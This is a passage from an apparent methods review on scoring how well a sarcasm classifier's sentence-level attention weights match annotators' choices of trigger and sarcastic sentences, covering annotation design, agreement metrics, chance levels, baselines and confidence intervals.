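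Krippendorff's general formula for alpha can handle partial disagreement. It weights each pair of answers by a distance, which can be small when the answers overlap. One simple distance is the fraction of sentences chosen by either person that only one of them chose. The distance between {2} and {2, 3} is then 0.5, and the distance between {2} and {4} is 1. Passonneau (2006) described another distance for comparing sets, MASI, and used it to measure the reliability of annotations. A cruder option is to treat each sentence as a yes-or-no question and compute alpha over those answers.

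Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted coefficients similar to alpha may suit many annotation tasks better, but that their values are even harder to interpret. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) add in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* that few researchers have studied how well the distance-based version of alpha works on complex annotations. Publishing the votes for every sentence would let readers try more than one measure.

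### How instructions change what people mark

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the instructions matter. They showed workers 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, each with its correct label or answer, and asked them to mark the important words. They varied only the instructions. Three workers annotated each text.

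| Instruction | Words marked, film reviews | Words marked, questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the label | 36% | 32% |
| Mark words critical for predicting the label | 29% | 43% |
| Mark parts that support the label | 32% | 30% |
| The same, with examples that mark few words | 36% | 33% |
| The same, with examples that mark long phrases | 45% | 38% |
| Mark a word if removing it would lower your confidence in the label | 21% | 20% |

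On the film reviews, workers who saw examples with long phrases marked more than twice as many words as workers given the removal instruction. Examples did not increase agreement between workers, which was highest on the reviews with the removal instruction.

The examples that Ghosh and colleagues gave could also have encouraged workers to mark several triggers even where one stood out. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found that workers on a related task copied patterns from the examples they were shown. They studied 14 collections, mostly of questions that workers had written to test language-processing programs. On average, 73% of the examples in a collection's instructions shared a word pattern, and about 61% of workers' items followed it. When the researchers collected new questions for two of the collections without showing examples, the pattern became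 much less common. Writing questions gives people more freedom than marking sentences, so these percentages don't apply to the trigger task. To reduce copying, Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a varied pool of examples. For the trigger task, that pool should include posts with only one trigger.

Instructions can also change how well a program seems to agree with people. Chiang and Lee compared their workers' answers with several methods that score the importance of each word to a classifier. With the same classifier, the integrated gradients method had an agreement score of 0.47 on the film reviews when workers followed the removal instruction and 0.34 when they had seen the long-phrase examples. Two related methods, gradient and smooth gradient, stayed almost level, at 0.42 and 0.41. Integrated gradients therefore scored higher than both with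 the removal instruction and lower than both with the long-phrase examples, so the choice of instruction can affect which method looks best. Chiang and Lee did not test attention weights, but how well those weights match people's choices could depend on the instructions in the same way.

### Decisions for anyone repeating the experiments

Asking workers to choose one sentence makes scoring simple and allows ordinary alpha, but it forces them to pick arbitrarily when several sentences are sarcastic. Allowing several choices fits triggers better, because a reply often mocks an argument that runs over two or three sentences. However, some people will then mark everything relevant and others only the main point. A new study could get both kinds of answer by asking workers to mark every sentence that qualifies and then name the most important one. An option for "the whole post" would also help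 with replies that are sarcastic throughout, which the second experiment did not allow for.

The wording should make clear whose reasons workers should give. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) defines rationales in text classification as the phrases or sentences that most support the annotator's own decision. Asking workers what persuaded them fits that definition and doesn't require them to guess about other readers. Asking what would persuade someone else might produce a more complete answer, since workers may include context they didn't need themselves. The trigger question is about what provoked the person who wrote the reply. A removal question could bring it closer to the worker's own judgment: "Would this reply seem less sarcastic if the previous post had not contained this sentence?" It would also resemble an erasure test on the classifier.

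Showing the label ensures that everyone explains the same decision, and it gives every post the same number of answers. But a worker who doesn't find the reply sarcastic still has to choose a sentence. This can happen with Reddit posts, where the writer supplied the label, and with Internet Argument Corpus posts, where the label needed only a majority. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, let annotators choose a label first and then mark the evidence for it, partly because people often make mistakes when they explain other people's choices. In a sarcasm study, workers could first judge whether the reply is sarcastic, and only those who answer yes would pick a sentence, so some posts would need extra workers.

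Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also collected judgments from 744 people in six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, and found that the groups differed systematically in the evidence they marked. The evidence taken from 16 Transformer models was generally closest to what older and white annotators marked. Sarcasm about politics or religion may divide readers at least as much as film reviews do, so a study with five anonymous workers per post should at least record who they are.

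Adding workers makes the majority vote only modestly more reliable. Suppose each worker independently has a 60% chance of choosing the sentence that most readers would choose. That sentence gets a majority 68% of the time with five workers, 73% with nine, and 79% with fifteen, at three times the cost of five.

Careless workers are another problem, and selecting workers by approval rate only partly solves it. When Chiang and Lee accepted workers with approval rates above 80%, workers marked no words in about 17% of their answers to the common-sense questions, despite a warning that such answers would be rejected. With a cutoff of 95%, which Ghosh and colleagues used, the share was about 1.7%. Some workers above that cutoff still marked only the first word or chose words at random, so Chiang and Lee selected workers by hand for their main experiments. Including a few posts with an obvious answer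 would catch some careless workers.

A majority vote reduces the answers on a post to the sentence or sentences that most workers chose. This makes the answers easy to compare with the top attention weight, but a three-to-two split then counts the same as a unanimous choice. Keeping the full distribution of votes preserves this difference and suits a comparison with attention weights, which are also spread over the sentences. Chiang and Lee instead compared each method's output with the answers of all three workers and kept the best match. This allows for several valid answers, but it also gives a method full credit for matching one careless worker.

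Five votes on a post can split two, two and one, which leaves no majority. Ghosh and colleagues used majority voting but did not explain how they handled such posts. Dropping them leaves only posts with a clear answer, but it removes the harder posts and makes people look more certain than they were. Accepting either of the tied sentences keeps the post in the study but makes a match with the attention weights easier. More workers can break a tie that arose by chance, but they won't settle a post that has two sarcastic sentences. It is best to fix the rule before looking at the attention weights and to report how many posts it affected.

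A new study should publish both its instructions and its rules for selecting workers, as Ghosh and colleagues did. Many studies omit one of these. Chiang and Lee reviewed the seven collections in ERASER, a widely used benchmark of human rationales, and found that three described the annotators' qualifications but not the detailed instructions, while the other four did the reverse. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), which draws on several annotation studies, lists differences in the number of annotators and the detail of the instructions among its limitations.

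## Scoring the agreement between weights and choices

Attention gives every sentence a number, while annotators mark only some sentences. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch for words, where the weights are continuous and their size depends on the length of the text, but people mark only a few words. Every metric ignores some information to handle this mismatch, so the same weights can score well on one metric and badly on another.

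The invented post below shows how much the metrics can differ. Five annotators could each choose several sentences, and they cast eight votes in all.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Votes | Share of the eight votes | Majority choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.125 | No |
| 2 | 0.35 | 4 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.375 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | No |

### Top-1 match and the weight on the chosen sentences

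Top-1 match checks whether the sentence with the highest weight is also the majority choice. Here the two differ, because sentence 1 has the highest weight but only one annotator chose it. The metric ignores all the other weights, so the result would be the same if sentence 1 had a weight of 0.97 instead of 0.40, which is only slightly higher than the 0.35 on the majority choice.

Ghosh and colleagues used this metric in their first sarcasm study. They compared the top-weighted sentence with "the sentence" selected by majority vote, but workers could mark several triggers, so two or three sentences could each win a majority. They don't say whether a match with any of these counted. The stricter rule would accept only the sentence with the most votes, which is sentence 2 in the invented post.

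Agreement can also be scored without a majority, as the share of annotators who chose the top-weighted sentence. In the invented post, one of the five annotators chose that sentence, so the score is 0.20. This measure needs no special rule for ties, such as when votes split two, two and one, and matching a unanimous choice scores higher than matching a narrow one.

Adding up the weights on the chosen sentences gives partial credit. Sentences 2 and 3 have a total weight of 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50, the same total they would have under uniform weights of 0.25. The total also ignores how the weight is divided among the chosen sentences, so weights of 0.49 and 0.01 would score the same as 0.25 and 0.25.

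### Average precision and the precision-recall curve

Average precision measures how close the sentences annotators chose come to the top when all sentences are ranked by weight. For each chosen sentence, one calculates the share of sentences up to that rank that annotators chose, then averages these shares. In the invented post, the chosen sentences rank second and third. One of the top two sentences was chosen, and two of the top three were, so average precision is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 0.58.

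This is one way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The curve shows precision and recall as the cutoff moves down the ranking. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of human rationales, uses AUPRC for methods that give each word a score. Studies should state how they calculated the area, because different calculations can give very different results on short texts. In the invented post, joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives 0.42 instead of 0.58.

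Both versions use only the order of the weights, not their size. They also depend on how many sentences people chose, since a random ranking scores higher when more of its entries are correct. The area under the ROC curve avoids this second problem because a random ranking gets 0.50 on average, however many sentences people chose. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, drew such a curve for word-level attention by plotting, for every cutoff, the share of marked words selected against the share of unmarked words selected. The area equals the chance that a randomly picked item that people chose outranks a randomly picked item they didn't choose. In the invented post, sentences 2 and 3 both outrank sentence 4 but not sentence 1, so the area is 0.50, the same as the average for a random ranking.

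### Thresholds, scaling and F1

The F1 score introduced with the classifiers can also measure agreement on sentences, but it needs a yes-or-no selection. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 on the raw weights would select nothing in the invented post, and long posts rarely have a weight that high. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues therefore used min-max scaling before applying a cutoff of 0.5:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j - \min_k \alpha_k}{\max_k \alpha_k - \min_k \alpha_k}$$

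The scaled weights in the invented post are 1, 0.83, 0.17 and 0, so the cutoff selects sentences 1 and 2. People also chose two sentences, but the two sets share only one, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Selecting all four sentences would leave precision at 0.50 but raise recall to 1 and F1 to 0.67.

Scaling discards the difference between concentrated and nearly uniform weights. Weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, as if the first sentence had received much more weight than the others. If all the weights are equal, the formula divides by zero. Scaling preserves the order of sentences within a post, so the post's average precision stays the same. The result does change when a researcher pools the sentences of many posts into one ranking, where a raw weight of 0.30 would be below average for a post with three sentences and above average for one with seven.

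DeYoung and colleagues apply F1 in two ways to methods that select parts of a text outright. Token F1 compares individual words. IOU F1 compares passages using intersection over union, which is the number of words two passages share divided by the number that appear in either. A passage counts as a match if this ratio is above 0.5. They thought exact matching was too harsh because one extra word would turn a match into a miss, even though it usually wouldn't change the meaning.

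The two versions can differ widely. In one of their tests on film reviews, a model trained without human rationales got a token F1 of 0.32 but an IOU F1 of only 0.01. This can happen when a model selects many of the marked words without reproducing the marked passages. In the invented post, the selected sentences are 1 and 2 and the chosen sentences are 2 and 3, so the two sets share one sentence out of three. If each pair counts as one passage and all sentences are equally long, the ratio is 1/3 and the IOU F1 is 0. If each sentence counts as its own passage, sentence 2 matches itself and the IOU F1 is 0.50.

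Token F1 is still used as a plausibility score. In *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026) had three annotators mark the words that explained each disaster tweet's label, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The words their system selected had a token F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4.

All these scores treat an unchosen sentence as a wrong answer. DeYoung and colleagues point out that a human rationale may be sufficient to support a label but omit other good evidence, so they collected comprehensive rationales for part of their benchmark. In the second sarcasm experiment, workers had to pick exactly one sarcastic sentence, so a high weight on another sarcastic sentence counts as an error.

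### Rank correlations

Spearman's correlation compares the order of the sentences by weight with their order by votes. If $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of sentence $j$ and there are $n$ sentences without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The sentences of the invented post rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by weight and 3, 1, 2, 4 by votes. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 0, so Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 − 36/60 = 0.40. Kendall's tau compares pairs of sentences. The two rankings put four of the six pairs in the same order and two in the opposite order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

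Both correlations count the order of the unimportant sentences as much as the order of the best ones. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), a study of LSTM attention over words, compared attention with other importance scores and found Kendall's tau often misleading because the order of the low-scoring words added noise. The study used Jensen-Shannon divergence, explained below, and Pearson's correlation, which takes the size of the weights into account. Pearson's correlation between the weights and votes in the invented post is 0.31.

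Ranks are also unstable when weights are close. Moving 0.03 of weight from sentence 1 to sentence 2 would give weights of 0.37, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.10. Top-1 match would then succeed, average precision would rise from 0.58 to 0.83, and Spearman's correlation would double to 0.80. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used Kendall's tau to check whether attention weights indicate how much information each hidden state carries. Models with low tau tended to have more uniform weights. When the researchers changed the attention step to spread the weights further apart, tau stayed the same or improved in 85 of 99 models.

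Sentences often tie, because each can receive only zero to five votes from five annotators. The formula for $\rho$ above doesn't hold when there are ties. Instead, tied sentences usually get their average rank, and $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation between the ranks. When all five annotators choose the same single sentence, every other sentence ties at zero, and top-1 match is easier to interpret than $\rho$.

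The sign of a correlation also matters. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) compares attention with eye-tracking records, which show how long and how often people looked at each word. It takes the absolute value of Spearman's correlation for each sentence and averages the results, so weights that exactly reverse the human order count as perfect agreement. Comparing learned attention with random numbers still gave an average of 0.22 on one collection and 0.20 on the other. The problem is worse for short posts. With four sentences, random orders have an average absolute correlation of 0.50, higher than the 0.40 in the invented post.

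Pooling data can also mislead. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot compared human marks with a simple score based on word similarity. The correlation over all words was about 0.5, with a very small p-value, but correlations within single sentences varied widely and most were not statistically significant. Calculating a signed correlation for each post and then averaging gives each post equal weight and shows how much the correlations vary.

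### Distances between weights and vote shares

Dividing the votes by their total turns them into shares that sum to 1, like the weights. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. For the invented post it is

$$\tfrac12(0.275 + 0.15 + 0.225 + 0.10) = 0.375$$

This is the amount of weight that would have to move between sentences to make the two lists identical. Unlike a ranking, it changes smoothly, so the small shift that doubled Spearman's correlation would lower this amount only to 0.345.

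Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, is another common measure:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

With the weights as $p$ and the vote shares as $q$, it is infinite for the invented post, because sentence 4 has weight but no votes. Swapping the two gives a finite but different answer. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each list with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

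$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Jain and Wallace used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far one set of attention weights differs from another. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that it is a good choice when one list contains zeros because it is symmetric and stays bounded. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no overlap. For the invented post, the average of the two lists is 0.2625, 0.425, 0.2625 and 0.05, and the divergence is 0.15. With natural logarithms it is 0.10, so studies need to state the base.

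A reference value helps show whether a divergence of 0.15 is low. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023), which compares attention in different language models, uses the divergence between two models that share their structure, size and training data but differ slightly in training. For sentence weights, one could use the divergence between two training runs of the same classifier, or between the votes of two groups of annotators. Uniform weights are a simpler reference. In the invented post, their divergence from the votes is 0.18, only a little worse than that of the attention weights, and their total variation distance is the same, at 0.375.

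These distances treat vote shares as degrees of importance. A sentence with four votes may not be four times as important as a sentence with one, because each annotator votes for any sentence that passes their own threshold. If all five annotators mark sentences 2 and 3, each sentence gets a share of 0.5, even if all five consider sentence 2 far more important.

### Setting the chance level

If people settle on one sentence in a post with $n$ sentences, a random pick matches it with probability $1/n$. If any of $k$ chosen sentences counts as a hit, the probability is $k/n$. For a collection of $N$ posts, the chance level is the average over the posts:

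$$\text{chance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

The chance level of agreement should be computed for each post and then averaged. If half the posts have three sentences, half have seven and each has one chosen sentence, the chance level is (1/3 + 1/7)/2, or about 24%. Dividing one by the average length of five gives 20%, which is too low.

The rule for counting hits has a larger effect. In the invented post, chance is 50% if either sentence 2 or sentence 3 counts and 25% if only sentence 2 does. A match rate of 40% would be well above chance under the stricter rule but below it under the looser one. To interpret a match rate, readers need to know how many sentences each post has and how many were chosen. Ghosh and colleagues gave no chance level for their first experiment.

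Other metrics need their own chance levels. One can estimate these by repeatedly shuffling the weights within each post and averaging the scores. The invented post has four weights, which have only 24 possible orders, so one can score every order and calculate the average exactly.

| Metric | Attention weights | Average over all orders | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 match with either chosen sentence | 0 | 0.50 | Higher |
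| Weight on the chosen sentences | 0.50 | 0.50 | Higher |
| Average precision | 0.58 | 0.68 | Higher |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.50 | Higher |
| F1 after scaling | 0.50 | 0.50 | Higher |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.40 | 0 | Higher |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | 0 | Higher |
| Total variation distance | 0.375 | 0.39 | Lower |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.15 | 0.22 | Lower |

The weights score worse than chance on two metrics, the same as chance on three and better on four. They rank the wrong sentence first, which lowers top-1 match and average precision. They also put little weight on sentence 4, which nobody chose, and this improves the correlation and distance scores. A researcher who tried all nine metrics and reported only the best score could claim agreement that the others don't support, so it is best to choose the metric in advance.

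Chance levels vary widely across the ERASER benchmark because the share of marked words does. DeYoung and colleagues report that attention reached an AUPRC of 0.606 on a set of short common-sense questions, where random scores got 0.594. On a set of long medical articles, attention reached only 0.506 but beat chance by far more, since random scores got 0.014. On a collection for checking factual claims, attention scored 0.235, slightly below the 0.244 for random scores.

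### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa combines the match rate and the chance level in one number:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Cohen's method calculates $p_e$ from how often each side makes each choice. In the invented post, the scaled weights select sentences 1 and 2, and people choose 2 and 3. The two sides agree on two of the four yes-or-no decisions (sentences 2 and 4), so $p_o$ is 0.50. Each side selects half the sentences, so $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.

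With one choice per post, kappa can use the sentence's position as the category. Suppose every post has three sentences. The top weight falls on the last sentence in 90% of posts and on each of the others in 5%, while people choose the last sentence in 80% and each of the others in 10%. The agreement expected by chance is then 0.90 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.73. If the observed match rate is 76%, kappa is 0.11. With a chance level of one third, the same formula would give 0.64.

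The large difference arises because people and attention weights both favor the last sentence. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, discounts almost all of the agreement that results from this. That can be too strict, since most of the sarcasm may really be in the last sentence. But a program that always picked the last sentence would match people in 80% of these posts, more than the attention weights do.

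Calculating $p_e$ is harder when posts differ in length, because a three-sentence post cannot have a match at sentence 5. One solution is to calculate $p_e$ separately for each length, then average the values in proportion to the number of posts of each length.

### Baselines that a score should beat

A random pick is a weak opponent. If a simple rule that involves no training matches people as often as the attention weights do, the weights add nothing to the rule as a way of finding the key sentence. Four rules suit the sarcasm posts:

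- *First sentence.* Writers often state their main claim first, and a reply may mock that claim.
- *Last sentence.* Writers may finish with the most provocative remark. An LSTM's last state can also reflect the whole post, so training may favour it whatever the last sentence contains.
- *Longest sentence.* A long sentence has more room for a cue, and annotators may choose it for the same reason.
- *Most words shared with the reply.* A reply often repeats what it mocks. For the sarcastic sentence, the rule would count words shared with the prior turn.

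The last rule is especially important because annotators seem to use something like it. In the exchange where workers preferred the sentence about a man's mum, apparently because the reply mentions mothers, Ghosh and colleagues found the top weight on a sentence containing "disgusting" and "sickening". Counting identical words would miss the link between "mum" and "mothers", but comparing word vectors would probably catch it. The rule should also ignore very common words such as "the", or it will mostly favor long sentences.

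Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot built a baseline of this kind for textual entailment. They scored each word by its similarity to the words of the other sentence, leaving out common words. These scores matched the words people had marked more closely than their LSTM's attention did. The attention put much of its weight on articles and punctuation.

In the sarcasm classifier, the weights on the prior turn do not depend on the reply, so it would not be surprising if a rule that reads the reply matched human choices of the trigger sentence more often. The rule would then be more useful to a developer who wanted to show users that sentence. For the sarcastic sentence, another rule could pick any sentence with an emoticon or an interjection such as "ah" or "hmm", since Ghosh and colleagues noticed that the highest weights in replies went to sentences with such markers.

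Trying several rules on the test posts and reporting the best one slightly favours the baselines, because a rule may score best by luck. Choosing the rule on other annotated posts avoids this.

### The human ceiling

People disagree about the key sentence, so a match rate of 100% is an unreasonable target. The human ceiling is the match rate one more annotator would achieve. To calculate it, one compares each annotator's choices with the majority choices of the others.

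The votes in the invented post could have come from the five choices below. With four annotators left, a sentence needs three votes for a majority.

| Annotator | Choice | Majority of the other four | F1 against the other four | F1 against all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 2, 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| C | 2, 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| E | 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
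| Average | | | 0.53 | 0.77 |

The annotators average 0.53 when each is scored against the majority of the other four, and 0.77 when the majority includes their own votes. The model should be scored against the same five majorities of four annotators. The scaled attention weights select sentences 1 and 2, which gives an F1 of 0.50 when the majority chose sentences 2 and 3, and 0.67 when it chose sentence 2 alone. The model's average is 0.60, slightly better than the annotators' 0.53. Scoring against the majority of all five reverses the order, with 0.50 for the model and 0.77 for the annotators.

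The reversal depends on how ties count. If two votes out of four were enough, every majority in the table would consist of sentences 2 and 3, and the scores would return to 0.77 for people and 0.50 for the model. Leaving out one of five annotators creates many such ties, so studies should state how they count them. With seven or nine annotators, the result would depend less on that rule.

DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority on six of their seven collections, and the average F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.87. In at least some of these comparisons, the majority included the annotator's own marks. On film reviews, which had two annotators, precision was 0.69 but recall was 0.99. A majority of two presumably means both, so each annotator must have marked nearly everything in it, which would explain the high recall.

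The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading because a model can exceed it. A majority vote removes some individual quirks, so a program that always found the majority choice would score higher than most of the annotators. A score near the ceiling means that replacing one annotator with the model would change agreement very little.

### Confidence intervals for a match rate

The sarcasm experiments used 60 to 100 posts from each collection, so match rates are uncertain even if everything else is perfect. Suppose the top weight matches people's choice in 34 of 85 posts, or 40%. The simplest 95% confidence interval is

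$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

which gives 40% ± 10 points. This formula works badly when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0 or 100%. With no matches in 30 posts, it would give an interval from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval is more reliable:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

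For 34 matches in 85 posts (40%), the 95% Wilson interval for the match rate runs from 30 to 51%. For 4 matches in 30 posts (13%), it runs from 5 to 30%, while the simpler normal approximation gives 1 to 25%. For no matches in 30 posts, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 11%. Estimating a match rate of 40% to within five percentage points would take about 370 posts.

When comparing attention with a baseline on the same posts, only the posts where exactly one of them matches the human choice help show which is better. Suppose attention matches in 34 of 85 posts and the last sentence in 30, and that attention alone matches in 16 posts and the last sentence alone in 12. If a fair coin decided each of those 28 posts, the split would be at least as uneven as 16 to 12 in 57% of cases, so a lead of four posts is weak evidence that attention is better.

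The Wilson formula applies to counts of hits, so it does not work for average precision or the distances. A researcher can use the bootstrap instead, which means drawing 85 posts at random from the 85, allowing repeats, recalculating the average score, and repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval. If several posts come from the same discussion, the researcher should draw whole discussions rather than single posts, because posts in the same discussion may have similar topics and writers.

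### Repeating the training

A confidence interval computed over posts applies to only one trained classifier. Retraining the same design can produce different attention weights, because the vector that scores the sentences starts with random values. On forum posts, attention improved classification only slightly, so two runs could label posts equally well while giving the highest weights to different sentences.

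In their second study, Ghosh and colleagues reported each model's F1 scores without a spread over several runs. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues repeated every run three times to allow for variation in the scores. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and training a small LSTM takes little enough compute to do ten or more.

Each run should have its own match rate. Five runs with rates of 35, 38, 41, 44 and 47% have a mean of 41% and a standard deviation of about 5 points. Reporting only the best run would hide both figures. Averaging the weights over runs before scoring them doesn't measure how well any one classifier's weights match human choices, because no single classifier used those averages to reach a decision.

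Another useful measure is how often two training runs give the same sentence the highest weight. If they agree on only half the posts, one run's match with human choices may depend heavily on the random starting point.

### Which metric suits which annotations

| Annotators provide | Suitable metric | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence each | Top-1 match, or the share of annotators who chose the top-weighted sentence | Average of 1/n, and the position baselines |
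| Several sentences, reduced to a majority choice | Average precision for each post, or F1 after scaling | The same weights in random order |
| Several sentences, with all votes kept | Jensen-Shannon divergence or total variation distance | Uniform weights, and a second group of annotators |
| Every sentence that qualifies, plus the most important one | Average precision for the full set, top-1 match for the most important | Random order for the set, 1/n for the single sentence |
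| Marked words or passages | AUPRC for scores, token F1 or IOU F1 for selections | Random scores on the same texts |

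## How often the weights and the people agreed

Ghosh and colleagues reported one top-1 match rate for the first experiment and four for the second.

| Experiment | Collection | Sentence people looked for | Posts | Matches | Match rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Internet Argument Corpus | Trigger | 85 | 35 | 41% | 31 to 52% |
| Second | Internet Argument Corpus | Trigger | 60 | About 31 | 51% | 39 to 64% |
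| Second | Reddit | Trigger | 100 | 30 | 30% | 22 to 40% |
| Second | Internet Argument Corpus | Sarcastic sentence | 60 | 15 | 25% | 16 to 37% |
| Second | Reddit | Sarcastic sentence | 100 | 13 | 13% | 8 to 21% |

The papers give only the match rates, so the counts and Wilson intervals are calculated from those rates and the numbers of posts. No whole number of matches in 60 posts rounds to 51%, since 30 matches would be 50% and 31 would be 52%. Ghosh and colleagues either cut off the decimals or scored slightly fewer than 60 posts, perhaps after dropping some that had no majority choice.

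Both rates are lower for Reddit than for the Internet Argument Corpus. If the true rates were equal, a gap as large as the one for triggers would occur less than 1% of the time, and a gap as large as the one for the sarcastic sentence about 5% of the time. So the difference is probably real, at least for triggers, but it could come from the posts, the labels or the classifier.

The comparison also includes posts that the classifier got wrong. The classifier missed 18% of the sarcastic posts in the full test set. At that rate, it would have missed about 15 of the 85 in the first experiment. When it labels a sarcastic post as sincere, there is less reason to expect its top weight to fall on the sentence that provoked the sarcasm. Separate match rates for detected and missed posts would show how much these errors affect the overall rate.

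### The sarcastic sentence

Workers had to pick exactly one sarcastic sentence, so the chance level depends only on the number of sentences in the reply, ranging from 33% with three to 14% with seven. The 25% match rate on the Internet Argument Corpus equals the chance level if every reply had four sentences. The interval around that rate covers nearly the whole range of possible chance levels, so the result doesn't show whether the weights matched the workers' choices more often than chance.

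On Reddit, the 13% match rate is below even the chance level for seven-sentence replies. The actual chance level was probably much higher, because replies in the full Reddit collection have three to seven sentences and average 3.9, which puts their chance level between 26 and 29%. If the 100 replies in the experiment had similar lengths, random picks would have matched about twice as often as the attention weights did. In that case, random picks would produce 13 or fewer matches less than once in 300 repeats of the experiment.

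A score that far below chance would mean that the top weight tends to fall on sentences that people pass over. Counting replies without a majority choice as misses could have lowered the score, but probably not by enough to explain it. Even if 20 of the 100 replies had no majority, 13 matches in the other 80 would be only 16%.

Very short sentences may be part of the reason. The sarcasm markers that attracted the highest weights in replies can stand alone as sentences. In one worked example from the instructions, the reply's second sentence is just "lol", but the model answer is the third, "trade in your blinders for some spiritual light!" The classifier averages the word vectors in each sentence, so a marker that stands alone is not averaged with other words. The top weight could fall on "lol" or "whew!" while people choose the adjacent sentence that contains the mockery. Counting the words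 in the top-weighted sentences would be an easy way to check this.

### Could several sarcastic sentences explain the mismatch?

Ghosh and colleagues offer another explanation for the low match rate on Reddit, which is that many posts may contain several sarcastic sentences. The classifier and the workers could then choose different sentences and both be right.

But the workers agreed with one another far more than this explanation would suggest. Their alpha scores of 0.65 to 0.72 imply a minimum rate of agreement. The observed disagreement is (1 − α) times the disagreement expected by chance, which can't be much above 0.80 with five sentences. With an alpha of 0.65, the observed disagreement is at most about 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28, so two randomly chosen workers picked the same sentence at least about 72% of the time in five-sentence replies. The same calculation gives minimums of about 76 to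 78% for the other lengths.

If every reply had two equally sarcastic sentences and each worker picked one at random, two workers would agree 50% of the time. In four-sentence replies, alpha would be about 0.33, less than half the 0.71 that Ghosh and colleagues found.

The alpha scores combine the two collections, so agreement on Reddit alone could have been lower. But pairs of workers disagreed at most about 28% of the time across all 160 replies. Even if they had agreed perfectly on the 60 replies from the Internet Argument Corpus, they would have disagreed at most about 45% of the time on the 100 Reddit replies, and so picked the same sentence at least about 55% of the time.

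The explanation also requires an implausible number of sarcastic sentences. If the top weight always fell on a randomly chosen sarcastic sentence, it would match the majority choice half the time with two sarcastic sentences per reply and a quarter of the time with four. A match rate of 13% would require nearly eight sarcastic sentences per reply, but the replies have at most seven sentences.

A weaker version of the explanation could still be true. A reply may have one sentence that most people prefer and another that is also sarcastic, and the weights may often favor the second. The votes that Ghosh and colleagues collected could test this, because the top-weighted sentence should often have one or two votes if the explanation is right. If it usually had none, the weights would be favoring sentences that nobody found sarcastic.

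### Trigger sentences

The match rates for triggers are higher, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with people less on the sarcastic sentence than on the trigger. However, the chance level is unknown, because the papers don't say how many sentences won a majority or whether a match with any of them counted. For a single post it could be any of these:

| Sentences in the prior turn | One counts as a match | Two count | Three count |
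|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 7 | 14% | 29% | 43% |

The 41% match rate could therefore be above or below chance. The worked examples in the instructions all marked two or three triggers, which makes it more likely that several sentences won a majority. So triggers may have scored higher only because more sentences counted as correct.

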